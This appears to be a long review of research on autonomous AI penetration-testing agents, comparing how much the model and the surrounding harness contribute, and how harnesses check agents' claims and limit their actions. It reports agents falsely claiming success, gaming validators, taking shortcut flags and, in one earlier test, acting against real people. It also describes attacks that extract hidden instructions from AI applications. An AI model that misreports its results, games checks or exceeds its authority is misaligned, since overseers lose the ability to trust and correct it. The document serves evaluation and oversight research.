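AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no path planted by its designers for the agent to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

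GPT-6.2 Astra also needed far less computing than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the newer model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run. A better model gets more out of each token, so the effects of the model and the budget are hard to separate.

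The two models' methods matter more to this argument than their score. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its ranges before. If models can now make the tools they need during an attack, a harness like Incalmo, which supplies ready-made tools, should lose some of its advantage.

Flaws in the test made the task easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks. On the other hand, the agents had no internet access. AISI had already tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier test acted against real people, an incident discussed in its *Building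 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

None of those flaws explains the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so the result of zero against 12 may overstate the gap. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large but less extreme gap, with average success rates on multi-step scenarios of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

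### Nineteen models on 300 servers

AISI's ranges are realistic but few, and each model gets only a handful of runs. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 19 models a much smaller task on 300 servers. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three non-vulnerable ones. The agent received the server's address and had to gain control of it within set limits, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Each test ended with the first server, so it involved no lateral movement.

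All the models used the same harness, which had a basic loop, two scanners and a library of known exploits. It kept the last three turns in full and summarised everything earlier. Luo and colleagues avoided existing coding harnesses because their detailed instructions and workflows might have helped the models.

Each model had three tries per server and needed only one success, so the results are pass@3. Scores ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B on the servers with three sound services to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on the simpler servers, with Claude Opus 4.5 close behind Gemini. Adding two more sound services lowered the average score by less than three percentage points.

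Luo and colleagues then compared these results with LiveBench, a test of general ability. For the 14 models that had LiveBench scores, the correlation was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the other servers, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A model's general ability therefore predicted most of the variation in how well it attacked servers without a specialised harness. This is probably the best evidence for the view that the model decides the result, although 14 models are a small sample.

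The failures in the same study support the opposite view. Luo and colleagues attributed 46% of them to the tools they had supplied, because either a scanner could not identify the software or the library had no exploit for it. Another 42% came from the model misusing a tool, for example by scanning too little of the server or searching the library for too specific a name. Incalmo's task agents handle this sort of look-up in ordinary code. Luo and colleagues concluded that tools and their use, rather than reasoning, mainly limited the best models.

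The library also explains some of the successes. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a vulnerability made public after its training data ended, because the harness's library already contained a working exploit. The model still had to identify the running service and find the right entry.

The 300 servers also contain only 30 different vulnerabilities, each repeated on ten servers with different neighbours, so the test is less varied than the number of servers suggests. If the library lacks an exploit for one vulnerability, the gap affects all ten servers that have it. A different library might have raised every model's score, or helped the weaker models most, but this can't be determined from a study that used only one harness.

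### What a fixed harness cannot show

Keeping the harness the same is the right way to compare models, but it cannot show that a better harness would not improve the results. In the notation of the Binding Constraint Thesis, these studies measure $MV(H)$, the variation between models. They do not measure $HV(M)$, the variation between harnesses, which could be small or large even when $MV(H)$ is large.

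A large gap between models can be a sign of a poor harness. Suppose two models score 20% and 60% in a basic loop because the weaker one keeps getting commands wrong. A harness that handled the commands might bring both to 80%, and the gap would disappear. Something close to this happened with Incalmo, where weak and strong planners had similar scores. Evidence that a strong model gains little from a good harness would support the model view, but rising scores in a simple harness don't show this.

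The budget results have a similar problem, because a model can make good use of 50 million tokens only if the harness keeps its context from filling up. For its inference-scaling experiments, AISI added a component that compacts the history of the attempt so that the model could keep track of more of it. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of the harness and the model, but it notes that newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness, so the ability to use a large budget depends at least partly on the model.

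The step counts also don't show what kind of help a stalled agent needed. AISI notes that an agent may stop because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. A better model might fix either problem, but the right tool might also fix the first, and a harness that keeps a good record of the network might fix the second. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and expects that doing so could have raised their scores a little.

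Testing without defenders particularly favours large budgets. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders watching for intruders, and agents lost nothing by setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated controls, but no team to respond to them. On such ranges, an agent can use 100 million tokens on failed attempts and still get full marks if the last one works. A harness that lets an agent finish in a tenth as many actions as another will score no better, provided both finish within the budget. On a monitored network, every failed attempt gives the SOC another chance to notice, so past some point a longer run could make success less likely. RAND has called for tests with active defenders.

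## The view that a harness is there to check the model's claims and actions

The researchers in the tests described so far could score an agent without trusting it, because they had built the target and knew what success looked like. A company that runs an agent on its own network has no known correct result to compare against. It needs to find out what the agent did and stop it from doing things the company would not allow. On the third view, checking and restricting the agent in this way is the main job of a harness, even if the model supplies all the skill. This view is compatible with either of the other two, since it isn't about what raises scores.

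The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model works out what to try, while deterministic code, which always treats the same input the same way, controls what runs and keeps the record. The article promotes a product from the security company Pentera, but academic researchers have built harnesses on the same principle.

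### Why a report of success is weak evidence

In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the bug bounty programme for its open-source software. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google had already complained about hallucinated bugs in March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

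Part of the problem is arithmetic. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, compares looking for vulnerabilities to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that one in every 10,000 places an agent examines contains a real flaw, and that the agent is right 99% of the time, whether or not a flaw is there. The chance that a reported flaw is real is then:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{reported})=\frac{0.99\times 0.0001}{0.99\times 0.0001+0.01\times 0.9999}\approx 0.01$$

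For every real flaw, the agent would report about 100 false ones. To get even half of its reports right, it would have to cut its false alarms from one in 100 places to about one in 10,000. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a model that seems accurate can still produce mostly false reports.

Letting the agent run an attack is an imperfect check, because the agent can misread the result. In an example from Dolan-Gavitt, an agent seemed to have obtained a password file from its target, but a mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine.

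The security company Lasso measured how often agents wrongly claim success. Its study, described in TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026), ran five models in two general-purpose harnesses, LangChain's deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each pairing of model and harness attempted 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 attacks. The targets were simulated AI applications in fields such as finance and healthcare, not networks. The attacking agent could only send messages to the application, and tried to make it reveal its hidden instructions, disclose sensitive information or produce harmful content.

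The agents claimed 303 successes, but 155 of these were false, so slightly less than half of their claims were right. They also missed 30 real successes. Lasso's Michael Sromin told TechTalks that self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages fit a total of about 720 attacks better than 1,000, and TechTalks does not explain the difference. Both harnesses overstated success, by a factor of between 1.5 and almost 2.

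The "true" rate is also somewhat uncertain. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, attributes that rate to an independent evaluation process. Code can check whether an agent obtained a particular secret, but judging whether a reply is harmful usually takes a person or another model. Agents on a network might misjudge their results less often, since it is easier to establish whether they control a machine than whether a reply is harmful. The study is good evidence that agents shouldn't grade themselves, but it doesn't show how often a red agent falsely claims to have taken over a server.

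### Proof that ordinary code can check

Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing and created the XBOW benchmark. XBOW's agents have to supply evidence for each finding, which a validator then checks using code with no AI in it.

The simplest evidence is a canary, a hard-to-guess string that works like the flag in a CTF. The tester plants it where an attacker should not be able to reach it. It counts as proof only if the agent has no other way to learn the string. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the test coordinator receives only the canary's location and its hash, a kind of fingerprint that does not contain the string but lets the software recognise it.

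Canaries need the cooperation of the target's operator. Without it, the validator can require evidence that it can reproduce. For one type of database flaw, the agent supplies two requests that should make the database pause for different lengths of time. The validator sends both requests itself and times the replies. The agent can adapt the requests to an unusual application without changing the check.

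The designer still has to decide how much proof to demand. Suppose an agent claims it can read any file on a server. A validator that requires only one well-known file will accept some false claims, while one that requires a program that can fetch any file by name will reject some real flaws that are harder to exploit in a general way.

XBOW used this approach on many publicly available web applications, planting canaries and attacking each application many times. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had about 650 more issues to report. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports had become the hardest part to automate.

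### MAPTA's validation agent

A harness can also use a model as the validator. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, which has three kinds of agent. A coordinator plans the attack and can hand narrow tasks to sandbox agents, which run commands in an isolated environment. When the coordinator identifies a possible flaw, it writes a proof of concept, such as a sequence of requests or a script, and specifies the result expected if the flaw is real. A validation agent runs the proof, refining it if necessary, and returns a pass or a fail with evidence. On a real application, the evidence might be a change in the application's state or access to data that should have been private.

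David and Gervais ran the full system on copies of ten open-source applications, with access to their source code. MAPTA reported 19 vulnerabilities in six of them, 14 of high or critical severity, at an average cost of $3.67 per application. The design can therefore produce useful findings, but we would need to know how many false findings the validation agent rejected to tell how much it contributed. MAPTA's score of 76.9% on the XBOW benchmark doesn't measure that contribution, because those runs used a single agent and took the flag as proof.

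The validation agent is only partly independent. It has a separate role, but it is still a language model and runs in the same container as the sandbox agents, so files or settings left over from the attack might affect its result. David and Gervais acknowledge that it can reject a real flaw that appears only under different conditions. It can also accept a false one, especially when the application's owners intended a transaction that looks odd.

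*Automation-Exploit* (2026) also separates the two roles. Its attacking agents can only flag an apparent success, and a reviewer agent that writes no code then compares the attack with the logs and error messages. ARTEMIS, a harness that researchers tried on a university's live network, has a triage module for a similar purpose. A second model can catch many one-off mistakes, but it may share the first model's systematic errors.

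### How Ares keeps its record

Dreadnode, a company that builds security agents, uses fixed code for this checking. Its system, Ares, runs a red team and a blue team on a test network based on Game of Active Directory. On each team, an orchestrator agent directs the specialists. The red team has seven specialists, for work such as reconnaissance, lateral movement and gaining higher privileges, and the blue team has four, for work such as triage and threat hunting. The blue team reads logs and alerts and recommends a response, but cannot carry it out.

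Dreadnode divided the work this way because its first, general-purpose agents, with more than a hundred tools each, kept forgetting what they had tried. The specialists publish their discoveries to a shared store instead of sending messages to one another, and the orchestrator plans from that store.

Fixed parsers, not the models, decide what counts as a discovery, because a false one in that store could mislead the whole team. When a specialist runs a tool, the parsers extract any machines, credentials or privileges from the tool's raw output. If an agent claims to control a whole domain but the store has no evidence of it, Ares ignores the claim.

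Ares parses tool output to check that a tool reported the result, whereas MAPTA's validation agent repeats the attack to see whether it works. Parsing takes little enough compute to run after every action, so it can correct both the plan during the attack and the final report. But if the tool is wrong, the parser will record the mistake as a fact.

### Deciding which actions to carry out

A false claim of success wastes a tester's time, but a defensive agent's mistake can cut off a working server. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) therefore treats the model's output as untrusted advice. Its agents can investigate and report, but only the surrounding software can change the network.

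Each agent consists of three files. The prompt explains how to investigate. The context file describes the network, including which services are allowed and what each machine is for. The manifest specifies what triggers the agent, how many searches it may make, which fields its report must contain and which actions it may request. A new agent can use the same software as the others if it requests a type of action the software already supports. A reviewer can then see what authority the agent has by reading its manifest.

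When an alert arrives, the software starts the matching agent and gives it read-only access to a limited set of logs. The agent finishes by filing a structured report, which has to pass three checks:

- It contains all the required fields, in the right format.
- The manifest allows the requested action.
- The target of the action appears in the logs that the agent read.

The prototype enforces the format and action checks before it does anything. Barbieri and colleagues checked the targets only after each run, using the recorded searches.

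They tested two agents against a simulated attack on a small company network. One looked for command and control, the traffic between compromised machines and the attacker, and the other looked for exfiltration, the removal of data from the network. The only action either agent could request was to block traffic to a particular network address and port. The team planned 36 runs with six models, but the providers rejected every request to three of them, mostly because of outdated model names. That left 18 runs, three for each combination of agent and model.

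| Model | Command-and-control agent stopped the attack | Exfiltration agent stopped the attack | Runs with no valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 |

In the 13 successful runs, the attacker got no further than the first machine and took no files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the software first called the model, and it always targeted the attacker's address. In the other five runs, the attacker compromised seven machines and took four files. In one of those five, the agent filed a valid report but found no confirmed attack. In the other four, it never filed a valid final report.

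The failure with Haiku 3.5 shows how strict the rule is. The model wrote eight structured reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the software did nothing and the attack succeeded. Barbieri and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the model's conclusion might have changed after an earlier report.

These runs provide little evidence about whether the checks prevent harm. No agent requested a forbidden action or blocked the wrong address, so the only reports the software rejected were missing or malformed ones. Every run contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would block legitimate traffic when there is no attack. The team also didn't test a version in which the software acted on the models' free-form answers. That version might have stopped more of these attacks, but it's unknown how many mistaken blocks it would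 have made.

### One alert through the checks

Suppose a sensor flags an unusually large transfer from a company's payroll server at two in the morning. The software starts the exfiltration agent, whose context file records that the server sends a backup to an outside provider every night. The agent groups the outgoing traffic by program and destination and finds two large transfers. One is the backup, and the other comes from an unfamiliar program and goes to an unknown address. The agent's final answer determines what happens next.

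| Final answer | Result |
|---|---|
| A complete report requesting a block on the unknown address | The software blocks it |
| A complete report requesting that the server be shut down | The software refuses, because the manifest allows only network blocks |
| A clear paragraph naming the right address, but no report | The software refuses, and the transfer continues |
| A complete report with a wrong digit in the address, which matches nothing in the logs | The full design would refuse, but the prototype would block the wrong address |
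| A complete report requesting a block on the backup provider | The software blocks it, and the backup fails |

The last row is the most worrying, because the report passes every check. The checks confirm that the request is well formed, that the agent has the authority to make it and that the target is real, but not that the agent has understood the situation. Barbieri and colleagues note that the prototype lacks time limits on blocks and a second approval for shared infrastructure, either of which could reduce the damage.

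The manifest also limits what an intruder can achieve by planting misleading text in the logs. An agent misled by this text may request the wrong block, but it can't shut down the server. Barbieri and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### Where the checks fall short

A fixed check can only detect results that its designer anticipated. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledges that some flaws are hard to validate automatically, especially those in business logic, where the software works as written but lets someone do something the owner never intended. Code can confirm that one user read another's file, but not whether the application was supposed to allow it. For complex flaws of this kind, XBOW (2026) checks findings against a generated threat model, a description of what the application should protect, which brings back some of the judgement that fixed code was meant to avoid.

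Ares could face a similar problem as models improve. AISI saw the Astra models build their own tools on Zero Energy, and if a parser cannot read a new tool's output, a real discovery may never reach the shared store. A harness can keep claims based on such output on a separate list for a person to examine, although this gives the person more work.

Critics can also object that requiring structured reports limits capable models. The PocketAgents results partly support this objection, since four of the five failures were failures to file a report. But GPT-5.2, the most capable of the three models, had no trouble with the format, so the problem may shrink as models improve. Better models are less likely to help with the restriction on actions. If the right response is to isolate a machine and the manifest allows only a network block, even a better model can't isolate it. Whether that is a fault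 depends on how far the organisation trusts the agent. Restrictions don't always reduce performance, since Incalmo's short menu of tasks made its models far more successful.

Validators can be wrong even about the flaws they were designed for. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases in which a model satisfied XBOW's validator for one type of web flaw without finding a real flaw. A canary is harder to cheat because the model would have to guess its string.

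The target can also supply false evidence. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against a deliberately vulnerable web shop, with a program in between that could alter the shop's replies. Some altered replies made flaws look absent when they were still there. The study ran 225 pairs of tests, each pair with one test using unaltered replies and one using altered replies, and counted how often an agent obtained real evidence of the flaw and reported it correctly.

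| Flaw | Honest replies | Altered replies |
|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another's basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| A login token exposes password data | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| The shop runs an attacker's input as a database command | 44.0% | 0% |

When the replies were altered, none of the five models proved the database flaw in any run, although evidence was still available by another route. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, and much of the extra work was repetition. A validator that sent the same requests through the same program would have received the same false replies and rejected a real flaw. Independent checking therefore requires an independent source of evidence as well as a separate checker.

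Some organisations may prefer to have a person approve everything. According to The Hacker News, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, warns that reviewers' judgement gets worse when they face too many requests. Automatic checks can reduce how many decisions a person has to make, even if they can't settle the difficult ones.

Better models could weaken the case for separate validators. Dolan-Gavitt noted in 2025 that models might learn to check their own findings, since Google and OpenAI had used self-verification to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The case for controlling an agent's actions depends less on models being unreliable. An agent may correctly detect an intruder on a hospital's server, but the hospital may still want a doctor to decide whether the server can be switched off.

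## How much a harness adds when the model is held fixed

One way to test whether the harness or the model decides the result is to run two harnesses with the same model, tasks and budget. The scores should be far apart if the harness decides the result and close if the model does. Published comparisons rarely control for all three. A paper that introduces a harness often uses a newer model than competing papers did, sets its own budget and sometimes picks its own subset of the tasks, so a higher score could come from any of these changes.

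### The attribution problem

*Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) lists the scores of seven automated systems on the XBOW benchmark of web-security tasks, from 77% for MAPTA to 100% for the paper's own system, also called Mako. These scores don't isolate the effect of the harness, because the systems differed in other ways. MAPTA ran on GPT-5, while Mako used two Gemini models and could switch to the stronger one when the cheaper one got stuck. Another system, Shannon Lite, could read the target applications' source code. Mako's full campaign cost $479 in model fees, compared with $21 for MAPTA's. About 50 of Mako's tools were added or improved during the campaign, which used the same 104 tasks that produced its score, so the 100% doesn't show how Mako would do on a target it had not seen.

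Statistics can only partly separate the effects of model and harness in such results. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 leaderboard runs on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pairing of the two. But 39 of the harnesses appeared with only one model, and for most runs the split between model and harness came largely from the statistical assumptions. When only the 109 runs with a single disclosed model were included, the harness's share fell to 24%.

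### Plain agents on the XBOW benchmark

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) includes a comparison that most earlier papers lacked. It tests three plain agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each with GPT-5, on the whole XBOW benchmark.

The benchmark has 104 small web applications, each in its own container, covering 26 types of vulnerability. Each application contains one hidden flag, which an agent is supposed to get only by exploiting the application. According to Peng and colleagues, XBOW had penetration-testing companies write original challenges and kept them private until release to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. The challenges have been public since their release.

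The researchers planted a new random flag for each attempt, so an agent could not succeed by remembering an old one. The agent received the target's web address and worked in an isolated environment that hid the host computer. It could spend at most $0.75 on a task, and an attempt counted as a success only if the planted flag appeared in the transcript. Each agent attempted all 104 tasks twice.

| Plain agent with GPT-5 | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Solved at least once | Solved both times | Average cost per pass |
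|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex did best and became the baseline for judging two specialised harnesses, MAPTA with its validation agent and PentestGPT V2 with its difficulty score. MAPTA's published result is 80 tasks with GPT-5, or 76.9%. Codex averaged 67.3% with the same model. PentestGPT V2 reported 85.0% with GPT-5.2, and Codex with that model solved 84 and 82 tasks, an average of 79.8%. The architecture residuals, in percentage points, are therefore:

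$$\text{MAPTA: } 76.9-67.3=9.6 \qquad \text{PentestGPT V2: } 85.0-79.8=5.2$$

That is ten tasks for MAPTA and about five for PentestGPT V2. The two Codex passes give a rough idea of whether luck could produce gaps of this size. With GPT-5, the passes disagreed on 22 tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, two runs disagree on it with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance of a single run. The variance of one full pass is therefore about $22/2=11$, and its standard deviation is 3.3 tasks. Suppose MAPTA's score comes from one run and varies as much as Codex's. The standard deviation of the gap between that run and the average of two Codex passes is then:

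$$\sqrt{11+\tfrac{11}{2}}\approx 4.1\text{ tasks}$$

MAPTA's lead is about 2.5 times this, so it is unlikely to be luck alone. The same calculation for GPT-5.2, where the passes disagreed on 18 tasks, gives 3.7. PentestGPT V2's lead is less than 1.5 times that, so it could easily be luck.

The calculation accounts only for chance, and the comparison has other weaknesses. Dhakal and colleagues compared their own runs with published scores for the two specialised harnesses, obtained under different budgets, rather than rerunning those harnesses. They also had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets, so the three systems may have faced easier or harder versions of some targets, which could explain part of the residual.

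MAPTA also cost less, at $0.206 per task compared with $0.266 for Codex. Most of Codex's spending went on failures, which averaged $0.505 each, compared with $0.150 for successes. A harness that stopped hopeless attempts early could save a good deal of money, even if it solved no more tasks.

### Why two passes of 70 can cover 81 tasks

Codex solved 70 of the 104 tasks in each pass. It solved 59 in both passes, 11 only in the first and 11 only in the second, so its pass@2 result is $59+11+11=81$ tasks, or 77.9%.

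If an agent solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.3$, that is 30% for one attempt, 51% for two and 83% for five. Repetition doesn't help on tasks that the agent always solves or never solves, so a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k suggests that the agent is inconsistent.

Codex solved 81 tasks, one more than MAPTA, and with GPT-5.2 its two passes together solved 92, which also beats PentestGPT V2's published score. These totals don't show that the plain agent is as good, because Codex had two attempts at every task, at a total cost of about $55, while MAPTA's 80 came from a $21 campaign. A second MAPTA run could only have added to its total.

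The two-pass figure is useful in practice because a tester who cares only about how many flaws turn up might be happy to run a plain agent twice. In a CTF, the flag shows which attempt worked. But on a company's own network, the second run would produce more false claims as well as more real findings, and someone would have to check them.

### The choice of plain agent and the effect of newer models

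A harness can look much better when it is compared with a weak plain agent. Codex led the other two plain agents, OpenCode (an average of 55.5 tasks) and Pi (52), by 14 and 17 percentage points. Both gaps are larger than MAPTA's 9.6-point residual over Codex. If Dhakal and colleagues had tested only OpenCode, MAPTA's residual would have been 23.5 points, and with only Pi it would have been 26.9.

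Plain agents have harnesses too, so the gap between them is evidence that harnesses matter, though it may be weaker evidence about their design. Codex is OpenAI's own agent, and OpenAI's models may work better in it than in the others. Dhakal and colleagues did not test models from other companies. Codex also spent more than twice as much per pass, while OpenCode and Pi tended to stop earlier on tasks they were failing.

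A newer model made an even larger difference. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5, a rise of 25 points with no security components added. The spending cap also rose, from $0.75 per task to $1.50 and then $5.00, but that can't explain most of the gain, because GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, and GPT-5 solved fewer tasks than that in two passes combined. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens than either older model.

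This strongly supports the model view on short web tasks. It also makes XBOW nearly useless for testing harnesses with the best models. Codex with GPT-5.5 missed only eight tasks per pass, so a specialised harness could improve on that score by at most 7.7 points.

Flag counts also don't show how an agent succeeded. Koyalwar's *Watching Agents Work* examined runs on 54 web targets from Argus, a different benchmark. Half of the successes departed from the intended path, and on six targets agents got the flag without any exploitation. Changes to the harness moved the results by more than four tasks, enough to hide the four-task gap between the open and closed models in the study. Dhakal and colleagues' random flags rule out memorised answers, but they don't rule out these shortcuts or a model's memory of how a public challenge works.

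### When security instructions lower the score

Adding security instructions to the prompt is the simplest way to give a plain agent security expertise, but it lowered scores when Dhakal and colleagues tested it with Codex and GPT-5. The default agent's two scores were both 70. Adding a detailed security prompt to the task reduced them to 64 and 58, and putting the security instructions in a whole-system prompt reduced them to 60 and 68. Both versions cost more than the default.

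The drop with the detailed prompt is probably not due to chance, but the drop with the other prompt is less certain. Dhakal and colleagues tested only two prompts, so better instructions might have helped. But a designer who credits an improvement to security prompting should show that the unmodified agent does worse.

Peng and colleagues found a similar problem with external knowledge. When they removed the security knowledge base from six specialised harnesses, three scored clearly higher. Among them, Cruiser rose from 42 points to 57 and LuaN1aoAgent from 83 to 90. In the logs, the knowledge bases often returned material that didn't fit the target, which led the agents to pursue the wrong weakness. But tested exploits for specific known vulnerabilities did help.

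### Fifteen systems with the same model

Peng and colleagues avoided the main weakness of *Baselines Before Architecture* by running every system themselves. They gave 13 specialised harnesses and two nearly plain coding agents the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and ran each twice on 22 XBOW tasks. Each solved task earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130 over the two runs.

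The best specialised harness, CTFSOLVER, scored 88. The two plain agents, based on Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69, behind four specialised harnesses and ahead of nine. An automated version of PentestGPT scored lowest, at 18.

With the model fixed, the best harness scored almost five times as much as the worst, but most of that range lies below the plain agents' scores. CTFSOLVER scored 16 points higher than the better plain agent, while PentestGPT scored 54 points lower. Peng and colleagues traced many of the losses to poor memory management and to sub-agents that gave conflicting advice or failed to pass on their findings.

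Two of the specialised harnesses run on the same coding agents as the plain baselines. XBow-Competition adds a library of security skills to Kimi CLI and scored 77, five points above plain Kimi CLI. Tinyctfer adds security procedures and a note-taking tool to Claude Code and scored 68, one point below plain Claude Code. Its agent often wrote notes but almost never read them. Neither difference means much, because solving a single medium task in both runs is worth six points.

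Peng and colleagues mostly kept each harness's own step limit, so the budgets were not equal. Their results are still better evidence than a comparison of published scores. They suggest that a specialised harness can beat a good plain agent on web tasks, but that adding parts without testing them can easily lead to worse results.

### Five harnesses on Cybench

Different harnesses may succeed on different tasks, in which case using several could work better than using only the best one. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested this by running five harnesses on 33 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark drawn from past CTF competitions. All five used the same mid-range model, alias2-mini. Three were general coding agents, and the other two were the security harness CAI and GCAI, a small harness derived from it.

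The team then combined four of the five in two ways. In a race, all four worked on the same task separately, and the first flag ended the attempt. In the other, they could also post findings to a shared file, which the team calls a blackboard.

| Configuration | Tasks solved (of 33) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
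| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Separate runs of all but Vibe, added together | 17 | $8,841 |
| The same four in a race | 17 | $7,322 |
| The same four with a blackboard | 19 | $5,480 |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that a combination of harnesses is best, because the blackboard version solved four more tasks than Claude Code at a similar cost ($5,480 against $5,122). But Codex solved as many tasks as Claude Code for $1,713, so three runs of Codex would have cost about $5,140. The study does not include those runs, and without repeated runs of a single harness, we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining different harnesses and how much came from extra attempts.

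Some details support extra attempts as the explanation for the gains. CAI won four tasks in the blackboard run without reading the blackboard or writing to it. Three of those were among the five tasks that the paper lists as gains over the race. CAI had failed all three when it ran alone, so it seems to have succeeded by trying again. The blackboard run also led the race by only two tasks, and the race and the separate runs had differed on two tasks even though neither involved communication.

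There is a little evidence for diversity. In an earlier test, alias2-mini solved only 16 of the same 33 tasks with three attempts at each, so repeated attempts alone don't always solve 19. But that test used different limits on time and spending.

The paper's figures also conflict. Starting from 17, five gains and one loss would give 21, not the reported 19. The combined total for the four harnesses is 29 tasks in an appendix but 17 in the main results. The blackboard is a promising but unproven idea until someone compares it with repeated runs of Codex.

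### Reruns in coding studies

Research on coding agents has gone further in separating the harness's effect from the model's. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, the harness changed the success rate by at most eight percentage points, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The harness also changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

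Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed, a control that the CSI study lacks. On 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. When two harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs, the same harness solved it both times in five cases, and each solved it once in seven. So when only one harness solves a task in a single run, the difference may be luck. Harness diversity could still be useful elsewhere, since *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that the effect of changing harness varies widely between benchmarks.

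In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models each attempted 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in outcomes and the harness for 0.3%, with much of the rest due to the tasks themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment for the Binding Constraint Thesis, by contrast, the harness accounted for nearly eight times as much variance as the model. The most likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues included a harness with no error recovery, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used three working coding agents. Peng and colleagues' scores fit this explanation, because a badly designed harness lowered scores far more than a good one raised them.

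A harness can suit some models better than others. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed its rivals by eight to nine points with one model, apparently because it did not continue responses that hit a length limit. With another model, OpenCode led one of those rivals by 14 points on the hard tasks.

In security work too, the effect of a harness depends on the model using it. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds defensive harnesses for software security. A harness built for one model lowered another's success rate by 12.2 points but raised a weaker model's by 24.5 points. A harness built for the weaker model raised its success rate by 32.2 points.

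Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had four models search a real codebase for vulnerabilities, first with a minimal prompt and separately with a detailed prompt plus a map of how the program's functions connect. The detailed prompt and map raised the severity-weighted yield by 86% for a small model, 36% and 20% for two stronger ones, and 2% for GPT-5.5. Each figure averages only two runs, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the map. The pattern still supports the idea that harnesses mainly make up for what a model lacks.

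### Cochise as a common reference

Papers would be easier to compare if they all used the same simple harness as a baseline. Happe and Cito built Cochise, the 630-line planner and executor, for this purpose. A researcher can change the model and keep the harness, or add one component and measure the difference. CAI's core code is about 9,100 lines long and Incalmo's about 4,900, so it is harder to tell which part of either produced a result.

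Cochise also records every prompt, command and cost in a common format, labelled with the part of the harness responsible. Researchers can then work out how much of the budget went on replanning or recovering from failed commands. Happe and Cito published their logs with a replay tool, so other groups can study the attacks without setting up a Windows network that needs at least 32 GB of memory.

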